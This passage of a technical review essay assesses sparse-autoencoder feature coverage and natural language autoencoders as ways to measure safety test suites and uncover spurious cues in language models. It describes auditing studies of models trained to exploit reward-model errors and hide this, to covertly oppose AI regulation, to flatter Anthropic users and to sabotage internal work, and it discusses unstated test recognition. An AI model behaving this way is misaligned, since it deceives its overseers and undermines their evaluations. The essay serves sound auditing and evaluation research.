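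The tools also have different uses. Competency Gaps reuses answers to existing benchmarks, which takes little work, but it cannot test performance on a feature that no question activates. If no benchmark covers a certain kind of refusal, a tester would still need new prompts to learn whether the model handles it correctly.

### Features or text embeddings

A tester could look for gaps in the benchmarks used on any model, even one whose activations are secret, by using text embeddings. These are vectors from a separate network, which places texts with similar meanings close together. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) clustered embeddings to compare safety benchmarks. It found that WildGuardMix covered self-harm well, while a benchmark from the company Gretel gave more weight to privacy than to suicide.

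Bohacek and colleagues object that such groups are too coarse and reveal little about a model's specific strengths and weaknesses. They also want a fixed list that applies to every benchmark and comes from the model's own representations. To illustrate the difference in detail, they compare Competency Gaps with EvalTree, which uses a language model to describe the skill each question needs, clusters the embeddings of those descriptions and flags clusters with low accuracy. For the DeepSeek model on MATH, EvalTree reported weaknesses such as using Vieta's formulas for the roots of polynomials, while Competency Gaps pointed to multi-digit numbers and boxed numerical answers. A teacher would find EvalTree's description more useful, but an unlisted cue is more likely to resemble a boxed answer than a branch of algebra. EvalTree has the clear advantage of flagging a cluster only if its low accuracy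 is statistically significant.

*Less is Enough* (2026) gives a formal argument for measuring coverage with features. If a tester assigns each feature to a cluster of embeddings and counts the feature as covered when any text falls in that cluster, the estimate can be wrong, because a text can fall in the cluster without activating the feature. Counting active features directly avoids this error. This is true but gives little reason to prefer features, because the argument defines coverage as the coverage of features. If coverage were defined by embeddings, features would be the imperfect substitute.

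In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) described each text by the highest activation of every feature, which preserves short cues better than an average does. They tested this on 960 news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, writing style and whether they looked to the past or future. By selecting features related to one of these properties at a time, they could group the paragraphs by that property more precisely than they could with text embeddings, which kept grouping them by topic.

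Text embeddings sorted 1,000 solutions to GSM8K problems by subject, such as time, money and counting objects. Features related to reasoning sorted them by how the writer explained the solution, for example with "First" and "Then" or with "so" and "since". In a search for texts showing a model stuck in a loop, embeddings returned a text about loops, while features returned one that actually repeated itself. Cues such as exam layout also concern how a text looks rather than what it is about, so features seem better suited to finding them. In the sorting experiments, though, Jiang and colleagues had to name the property they wanted before selecting the features.

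Some of these advantages, such as splitting a vector into many readable features, don't require the tested model's activations. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to read texts from any source, including other models' answers. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, as *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) did with embeddings from a search system.

Bohacek and colleagues concede something similar when they suggest using another model's autoencoder for a model that has none. If Gemma's autoencoder shows the same gaps as Llama's, the gaps are probably properties of the questions. That is enough for a benchmark developer who wants to know which subjects are missing. A tester looking for a cue that only Llama reacts to would need Llama's own activations, and closer agreement between the two autoencoders makes them less informative about such a cue.

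## Feature coverage for shrinking benchmarks and writing new tests

Competency Gaps lists the features that a benchmark leaves out but gives little evidence that these gaps matter. Other researchers have used feature coverage to shorten benchmarks or write new training data, so they could compare coverage with an outcome, such as how models rank or how well a model performs after training.

### The footprint of a benchmark

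Running many versions of a model on every benchmark is expensive, and some questions add little information. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba looked for a way to measure this redundancy from features alone. The paper introduces SAEs for seven of the team's language models.

They run each question through one model and record which features are active at the last token. (The SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features on each token.) The features that are active on at least one question make up the benchmark's footprint, *F(D)*. The team then draws random subsets of *n* questions and calculates *c_n*, the average share of the footprint that a subset of this size covers. For a benchmark with *N* questions, feature redundancy is

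$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{1}{|F(D)|} \sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

The score is high if a few questions already cover most of the footprint, and if the footprint is small for the number of questions. Here are two invented benchmarks with three questions each:

| Features active on the three questions | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₃ | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, AB, AC | 2/3 | 8/9 | 1 | 0.85 |
| AB, CD, EF | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.33 |

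To check the score against real results, the team ranked 26 saved versions of models that differed in training length and data mixture. They compared the ranking from each full benchmark with rankings from random subsets of its questions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaging τ over every subset size, from one question to all of them, gives a second redundancy score, based on performance. Across 17 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning, the two scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85.

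Feature counts therefore carry information about test results, but benchmark length may explain part of this correlation. A random thousand questions will usually rank models well however long the benchmark is, so most subsets of a long benchmark agree with the full ranking. Feature redundancy also tends to rise with length, because later questions mostly repeat features already covered. Length is not the whole explanation, since GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, and SuperGPQA has fairly low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. But the team does not report the correlation with length held constant. In the Java study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, controlling for test suite size removed much of the link between coverage and fault detection.

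The scores average over all subset sizes, so a developer also can't use them to decide how many questions to keep. They show only which benchmarks are likely to be easier to shorten.

### Overlap between benchmarks

The team also used footprints to decide whether a suite needs two similar benchmarks. The overlap of benchmark *A* with benchmark *B* is the share of *A*'s footprint that *B* also activates:

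$$\text{Overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|F(A) \cap F(B)|}{|F(A)|}$$

MATH activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates 10% of the features that MATH activates. Both percentages are based on the same set of shared features, so MATH must activate about six times as many features as GSM8K.

For 28 pairs of benchmarks, the team compared the overlap, this time as a share of the smaller footprint, with how strongly the models' scores on the two benchmarks were correlated. The correlation between these two measures was 0.68. Models that train for longer tend to improve on everything, which makes even unrelated benchmarks look similar. After the team used MMLU scores to correct for general ability, the correlation rose to 0.76. That is accurate enough to be useful for a method that doesn't run the models on the benchmarks, though the 28 pairs aren't independent because they come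 from only eight benchmarks.

The team concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. This may be true for ranking models, which depends on average scores, but safety tests are often meant to find rare failures, and none of the 17 benchmarks tests safety. In the team's example of redundancy, one question asks what percentage of a person's spools of thread are blue, and another asks what percentage of a person's socks are red. The calculation is the same, so the second question adds little information about mathematical ability. In a safety suite, though, to find a spurious cue, a tester needs to compare prompts that make the same request with different surrounding text. The refusal experiment by Shaib and colleagues consisted of such prompts, and a tester who removed "redundant" ones might have missed the effect.

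### Writing examples for missing features

*Less is Enough* uses feature coverage to find and fill gaps in training data. The same method could also work for test suites. In the main example, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to recognise toxic requests.

They count feature *i* as active on a text *x* if its activation *z_i* passes a threshold δ on at least one token *t*:

$$A_i(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \max_t z_i(x, t) > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

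A short phrase can therefore cover a feature even in a long text, whereas the averages in Competency Gaps would dilute it.

Most of the 65,536 features have nothing to do with toxicity, so GPT-4o-mini selects the relevant ones. It reads the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, summarises them and judges their relevance using human-written criteria. The researchers then compare their existing data with a larger "anchor" collection that represents the task. Feature activation coverage (FAC) is the share of the relevant features activated by the anchor collection that the existing data also activates. The remaining features, 214 for toxicity, are missing from the existing data.

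The researchers fill each gap in two steps. First, a language model writes several texts from the feature's description, and the researchers use the SAE to find one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. The language model then writes more texts using this pair as a guide, and the researchers keep only those that activate the feature. For example, for a feature that responds to requests for help with cheating on tests, the model wrote a request, framed as help with a story, that asks how people cheat without getting into trouble.

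This produced 200 new examples for toxicity. The researchers gave the rival methods the same number of examples for each task:

| Task | Baseline | Best rival method | Examples for missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising toxic requests (AUPRC) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Following instructions (win rate against GPT-4 Turbo) | 1.8% | 11.1% | 21.3% |

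AUPRC measures how well a model ranks toxic requests above harmless ones. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 7 on this test set. The method also did best on two model-steering tasks, although these involved only five and seven missing features.

### Does coverage explain the gains?

Across synthetic data sets, the correlation between FAC and performance ranged from 0.72 for following instructions to 0.95 for toxicity. The researchers also varied coverage directly by writing examples for 30%, 60%, 90% or all of the missing features. Toxicity detection improved at each step, even when they kept the total at 200 examples, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that feature coverage predicts a separately measured result.

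It is less clear which part of the method matters most. Examples written for randomly chosen features gave an AUPRC of 50.6, compared with 62.6 for examples written for relevant features missing from the data. But random features are mostly unrelated to toxicity, so this comparison cannot separate the benefit of filling gaps from that of writing about toxic subjects. A better control would use relevant features that the data already covered.

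The exact list of missing features also seems to matter only moderately. When the researchers reversed 20% of the relevance labels, the new list overlapped 67% with the original, but AUPRC fell only to 59.7. The features also did not have to come from the model being trained. Qwen2 7B improved by 1.6 to 5.1 points more with examples based on Llama's features than with examples based on its own. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from subjects that many models represent. A tester looking for a cue that only one model reacts to needs different information.

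A tester could extend a safety suite in almost the same way, by comparing it with a large collection of real prompts, listing the missing features and writing prompts that activate them. But the procedure's success with training data doesn't necessarily mean it would produce useful tests, because a useful test has to reveal a fault that the other tests missed, not just improve the model when used for training. The request about cheating might help a model learn to recognise toxicity, but it would reveal no fault in a model that already handles such requests well.

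Selecting only relevant features for a test suite could discard a spurious cue, just as the filter in Competency Gaps could. For example, GPT-4o-mini rejected a feature that responds to the word "According", which is sensible when the aim is to teach a model about toxicity. Two people checked a sample of the features GPT-4o-mini had accepted for toxicity and agreed that 84% were relevant. They did not check the rejected features, so their audit could not show whether the filter had discarded anything that affects the model's behaviour.

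The score also depends heavily on the threshold. The new toxicity examples covered 82% of the target features at a threshold of 0 and 46% at a threshold of 1. A tester could compare two suites at the same threshold, but neither percentage measures how complete a suite is.

### Better coverage and more successful attacks

The Qwen team tried a similar method on safety training. They selected safety-related features of Qwen3-8B, found those that existing data did not activate, and generated requests for them. They paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. The new data covered 99.74% of the target features, while an equal number of ordinary synthetic safety examples left many uncovered. Coverage was this high partly because the team kept only requests that activated the intended feature.

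The team then trained the model on several mixtures of safety data and tested it on harmful and harmless requests:

| Safety training data | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 ordinary synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 for chosen features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
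| 120,000 real examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With the examples for chosen features, the model came close to the accuracy it reached with 15 times as much safety data. But this accuracy measure weights successful attacks and needless refusals equally, and the whole improvement over ordinary synthetic data came from fewer needless refusals. The share of successful attacks rose from 20% to 24%. All the error rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 requests of each kind. If so, the rise in successful attacks could easily be chance, but the drop in refusals is too large for that. Either way, almost complete coverage of the chosen features did not make the model more resistant to attack. The team notes that feature coverage alone does not guarantee better behaviour.

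### A list of safety features

To score a safety suite, a tester also needs a suitable set of features to measure coverage against. If every feature in a dictionary counted, prompts about cookery would raise the score as much as prompts about weapons. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a possible alternative set of 1,758 features of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with written explanations, all related to pornography, politics, violence or terror.

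They found these features with pairs of prompts. A language model rewrote each risky prompt to remove one concept and keep everything else as similar as possible. For instance, it turned an insult full of swear words into "What is the problem with your behavior?" Let *a* be the number of original prompts that activate a feature, *b* the number of rewritten ones that do, and *n* the number of pairs. The feature stays on the list if

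$$\text{Precision} = \frac{a}{a+b} > 0.75 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{a}{n} > 0.2$$

Suppose a category has 100 pairs. A feature that is active on 30 original prompts and 5 rewritten ones has a precision of 86% and a recall of 30%, so it passes. A feature that is active on 10 original prompts and no rewritten ones has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 10%, so it fails. The second feature might represent a rare form of the harm, which a suite is likely to miss.

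The pairs came from more than 70 risk categories, so the list again starts from harms that people named. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out privacy leaks, models that copy themselves, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals.

The length of the list also depends on the autoencoder. Weng and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same part of layer 17, each with a different limit on how many features could be active at once. The number of features that passed the filter and received explanations was 366 with a limit of 20 and 1,160 with a limit of 200. It was zero with a limit of 2,000, although that SAE reconstructed the activations most accurately. The total also changed between versions of the study. The preprint of *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reported 2,059 features. A suite that activated 1,500 features on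 both lists would score 73% with the preprint's total and 85% with the published one.

To check the explanations, Weng and colleagues asked a language model to predict from each explanation which parts of a text would activate the feature. The correlation between predicted and actual activation averaged 0.33 for explanations by DeepSeek-R1, the best of three models they tried. About 80% of the explanations scored above 0.2, the level they consider interpretable. The explanations are therefore informative but often miss much of what activates a feature. Some features on the list respond mainly to a text's form. Of three features linked to adult websites, two tracked patterns in the web addresses, so a prompt could cover them without sexual content.

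There is some evidence that individual features affect behaviour. When Weng and colleagues strengthened one profanity feature, the model gave unsafe answers to 98% of abusive English prompts, compared with none when they switched the feature off. Strengthening it also reduced the model's MMLU score from 50% to 38%, so the effect was not limited to profanity. The researchers have not tested most of the other features this way.

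The list could be the denominator for a narrow score, such as how well a suite covers known kinds of sexual or violent content for this one model. Exam layout would appear on the list only if it happened to distinguish risky prompts from their rewritten versions.

### The missing test with safety faults

No published study appears to have tested directly whether safety suites with higher SAE feature coverage find more faults than other suites of the same size. The closest result comes from *RACC*, whose coverage ranking picked out more successful jailbreaks than neuron-based measures did. One of its criteria is called "Safety Feature Coverage", but it counts PCA directions, not SAE features.

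Research on automated attacks also links coverage with finding faults, but it measures coverage across categories of threat defined by people. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search that found 47 vulnerabilities in the open model GPT-OSS-20B across six such categories. By removing parts of the method, the researchers found that requiring coverage of the categories prevented blind spots. This supports spreading tests across a known list of threats, but it does not show that spreading them across internal features would reveal threats missing from the list.

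A direct test would need models whose faults are known, but not to the people choosing the tests. *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates methods for investigating models with hidden behaviours, so its models are suitable. One of its tools gives an AI investigator the features active on 50 prompts, but it does not calculate a coverage score. Researchers could use such models to compare test suites of equal size, some chosen for feature coverage and others at random, by counting the hidden behaviours each suite triggers.

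They would need to leave out the existing tool's filter, which uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to discard features that look low-level or syntactic, because a spurious cue may be one of these features.

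## Finding unlisted cues from inside the model

The exam example is a quick check of which measures could expose a cue missing from the grid. Suppose the tested model's dictionary has one feature each for harmful requests, French and exam layout, and each feature outputs 2 when its property is present and 0 otherwise. In the original suite of 100 prompts, every harmful request looks like an exam question and every harmless one looks like a chat. A tester then adds the missing tests, which are 50 harmful chats and 50 harmless exam questions, half of each in French.

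| Measure | Original suite | With the missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grid coverage (harm and language) | 4 of 4 cells | 4 of 4 cells |
| Feature coverage | 3 of 3 features | 3 of 3 features |
| Pairs of features active together | 3 of 3 pairs | 3 of 3 pairs |
| NLC | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| On/off combinations of all pairs | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The harmful exam questions alone cover the layout feature and its pair with harm, and adding the missing tests lowers NLC. Only the last row, which applies the 2-way coverage of covering arrays to features, shows the gap. It starts below 100% because no test in the original suite has harm without exam layout or exam layout without harm.

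### Choosing among 134 million pairs

A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and many of their combinations will be missing from a suite by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on 1% of prompts, a suite of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of never activating both at once. A missing combination is informative only if the features are common enough that we would expect to see it. For example, half of the 100 prompts in the original exam suite are harmful and half are chats, so about 25 would be harmful chats if the two properties were unrelated.

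Jiang and colleagues use a score based on this comparison to find unexpected correlations in text. If *p(i)* is the share of texts that activate feature *i*, and *p(i, j)* is the share that activate both *i* and *j*, their score is

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

The score equals 1 if the features always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together. In the original exam suite, harm and layout score 1, while harm and French score 0. Jiang and colleagues keep only high-scoring pairs whose labels differ in meaning, to remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

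Jiang and colleagues tested the method by adding 10 texts with three planted correlations to 990 ordinary ones. The planted texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. Pairs matching these correlations passed the filter. A language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. However, the researchers knew which pairs to look for, and a tester who didn't would have to read through the top of a list drawn from nearly 2 billion pairs.

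The same toolkit found a real layout cue. Tulu-3, an open model, had learned from its training data to write "I hope it is correct" in response to maths prompts in a special format. This is harmless, but a scenario grid would miss this kind of reaction. The search used Llama's features and did not need Tulu-3's activations.

Features and ordinary reading can also reveal different things. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed training runs in which language models played the strategy game Diplomacy. The features revealed role-playing, garbled output and switches between languages, while a language model that summarised the runs found strategic behaviour and bugs in the game environment.

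### Switching features off

A correlation in the prompts does not show which property the model uses. In the exam example, switching off the layout feature would show whether the model relies on layout, because its answers would change only if it does. OpenAI similarly points out that the features whose activations differ most between two versions of a model do not necessarily cause the difference in behaviour.

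In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this idea to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier built on the small language model Pythia-70M. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Its training data had the same gap as the exam suite, because every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore learn gender instead of profession.

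Their method, SHIFT, estimates how much each feature *a* affects the classifier's error *m* on a text *x*:

$$\text{Effect}(a) = m(x \text{ with } a = 0) - m(x)$$

Marks and colleagues found 67 features with a large effect. For each, they read the texts that activated it most and looked at the words it made more likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and switched them off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

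| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features off, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

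The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the cue. Choosing features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them with the help of the balanced data. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

This is the best evidence that features can reveal which cue a model relies on when the data cannot. SHIFT also narrows the search to a few dozen features without examining every pair. Marks and colleagues write that it does not require knowing the cue in advance, but they built the data around gender and judged the features themselves. Someone who did not know that gender was the cue might still have noticed the gender features, since they only had to judge whether each feature concerned profession. A feature for layout would probably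 be easier to overlook.

Later benchmarks mostly do even less to test whether a method can discover unlisted cues. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT to compare dictionaries. A language model chooses the features to remove, or researchers choose them with a classifier trained to recognise the known cue. The second option measures how well a dictionary isolates gender once someone has labelled it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) improved profession accuracy by another 1.7% with specialised autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the experiment on three language models and matched SHIFT with a simpler method, a sparse linear classifier trained on the features, but the researchers still picked the gender features by hand.

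*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) switched off the 20 features most related to gender for each of four pairs of professions. One way of combining several dictionaries did worse than the baselines, possibly because it produced more than 20 similar features for gender, so switching off only 20 would leave the cue in place.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem they did not know about. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recounts that four human teams investigated a model with a planted objective. The model exploited errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and concealed this.

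*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic planted the objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. One was for recipes with chocolate, and another was against advising people to see a doctor. It then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences.

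Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it without remembering the answer. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were essential. The developers had used this task to improve the agents, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

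It is less clear that the features themselves revealed the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that earlier agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other data. The successful SAE may have helped mainly by letting the agents search for the documents that gave the objective away.

Sheshadri and colleagues had somewhat better results with an ordinary SAE. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and added up each feature's activation at the start of the model's answers. One of the 20 most active features activated when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged users to vote. These habits have little in common apart from the planted objective. Simple methods that used only the model's outputs did not reveal the objective. But the researchers already knew the objective,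 and they did not test whether this feature would have helped an auditor who did not know it.

In the original Llama, the feature responds mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry. Its label would therefore give little hint of the hidden objective, and a filter for safety-related labels might discard the feature. A single chemistry question could also be enough to count the feature as covered.

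*AuditBench* compares SAE features with ordinary testing. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. With tools that use another model to write varied prompts, it succeeded more than 50% of the time, while SAE features helped less. The features were most useful for a model that subtly opposed AI regulation. The investigator never found this behaviour by chatting with some versions of the model, but features for AI governance and regulatory frameworks were among the most active on 50 generic prompts.

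Another of these models gives only positive feedback when a cue in the prompt shows that the user is from Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator found this cue without looking inside the model, by having it write messages from imaginary users. Some of these messages mentioned working at Anthropic, and when the investigator sent them back, the model's answers became much more enthusiastic.

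### Descriptions instead of features

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the fixed list of features with a description in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one from two modified copies of the tested model. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a short description. The second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training makes this error small:

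$$\|h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h))\|^2$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, on seven safety evaluations and nine capability benchmarks. They took 50 random tokens from each answer and described the model's activation at each. They counted a transcript as showing test recognition if a grader found it in at least one description. Two researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

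On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted. On seven of those, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Of 50 control transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, 2 counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few control transcripts, the true background rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The method can also miss recognition. In the blackmail scenario, it found less recognition than the model stated openly, probably because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

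The researchers checked the measure in three ways, one of which was comparing tests with ordinary use. They also strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested, and the measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. This lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

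Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these checks don't show that the model believed it was in a test. An internal state that represented benchmark formatting or artificial prompts would have responded the same way. Either explanation would be useful to a tester looking for spurious cues, since benchmark formatting is itself such a cue. But the checks don't show whether the state changed the model's answers. The researchers also wrote the grader to look for signs of a test, so they measured a cue they already suspected.

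Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 provide a better example of discovery. They sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts, each with a different language.

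The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They then found such data, which is strong independent support for the explanation. The descriptions helped the researchers trace the fault to the model's guess about the user's native language, which a tester might not have thought to vary. The fault itself was already obvious, because the answers were in the wrong language.

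The autoencoder also helped agents auditing the model with the hidden objective to identify that objective without access to the training data. Adding SAE features did not reliably improve success in any setting. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. When agents could search only the first part of the training data, which included the invented documents, they did well without the autoencoder, and adding it did not help. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

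Individual details in these descriptions are often wrong, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them with other methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor of one released autoencoder to compare correct descriptions with false ones. The reconstructor ranked the correct description higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. When the false description differed in only one claim, it ranked the correct one higher 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 percentage points), which is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

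### Predicting the effect of an edit

To confirm a suspected cue, a tester has to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that automates this without looking inside the model. CHIVE samples 30 answers to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

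In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers was wrong. The original names are a spurious cue, which CHIVE found for roughly the usual $1 to $2 per investigation.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether internal tools could help predict the effects of such edits. An AI predictor read a conversation and a proposed edit and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use SAE features, an NLA or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Predictors with these tools did no better than those that only read the conversation. This held for two tested models and three families of predictor.

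The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time. The experiment gave every predictor a specific edit to judge, so it does not show whether the tools could suggest cues that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

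Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar experiment with a layout cue. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge tried to tell from an NLA description of the activation at the last square whether that square had influenced the model. The judge's performance improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps but not afterwards, and a better training method did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

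### A trial with planted cues

Internal features and descriptions have helped people and AI agents find some unlisted cues, but finding one does not show how many remain. Researchers can, however, measure how many planted behaviours a search misses. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding many conversations with the models. If the same search had also found 14 natural behaviours, a simple estimate would be 20 natural behaviours in total, with 6 not yet found. This assumes that natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones.

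A trial of a coverage score could use the same approach by planting reactions to specific cues. Behaviours such as constant flattery would be unsuitable, because almost any test would trigger them. Anthropic has trained models that are closer to what such a trial needs, because they sabotage work during the company's internal use but generally not elsewhere.

The trial could work as follows:

1. One team trains many copies of an open model to react to one cue each, for example by refusing harmless requests that look like exam questions. It also makes copies with similar extra training but no cue.
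2. A second team, which doesn't know the cues, receives a large pool of prompts. From it, the team selects suites of equal size at random, with text embeddings, by feature coverage and by on/off combinations of features.
3. The first team runs each suite on every copy. A suite finds a cue if the copy trained to react to it behaves differently from the copies without a cue.

The cues must be rare in the pool, or random selection will find nearly all of them. A random suite of 200 prompts has an 87% chance of including a cue that appears in 1% of the pool, but only an 18% chance if the cue appears in 0.1%. There must also be many different cues, because if one method found 3 of 14 and another found 6, the difference could easily be chance.

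If coverage is a good guide for choosing tests, suites with higher scores should find more cues in the trial than other suites of the same size. If a high score is also evidence of completeness, the highest-scoring suites should miss few cues. Coverage could be useful for choosing tests without being good evidence of completeness, as Chen and colleagues found for code coverage.

Planted cues may be easier to find inside a model than natural ones, because the extra training leaves traces. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The autoencoders' descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the autoencoders had been built for the original models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026)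 recovered most of the secret words in similar models by describing how their activations differed from those of the originals. Testers usually can't make this comparison for a natural cue, because they have no version of the model without the cue.

The trial should therefore also include natural cues, and Karvonen and colleagues have published a suitable collection. Each of their successful edits identifies a cue, such as the names "max" and "min", and comes with a measured change in behaviour. Researchers could add the original and edited prompts to the pool and count how often each selection method picks both versions of a prompt.

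## How far a feature dictionary can be trusted as a yardstick

A test suite that activates 8,000 of 10,000 features has a feature coverage of 80%. If that figure describes the suite rather than the dictionary, a second team that trains its own dictionary for the same model should get roughly the same percentage and ideally find the same gaps. Branch coverage is reproducible in this way because two testers with the same program count the same branches.

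### Same data, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A feature counted as shared if matching on encoder weights and matching on decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. In a dictionary of about 33,000 features for the small model Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others.

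Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each for GPT-2. They matched features by a looser rule that compared only decoder directions, and found that a feature reappeared on average in 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly all of the other dictionaries and 10% in almost none.

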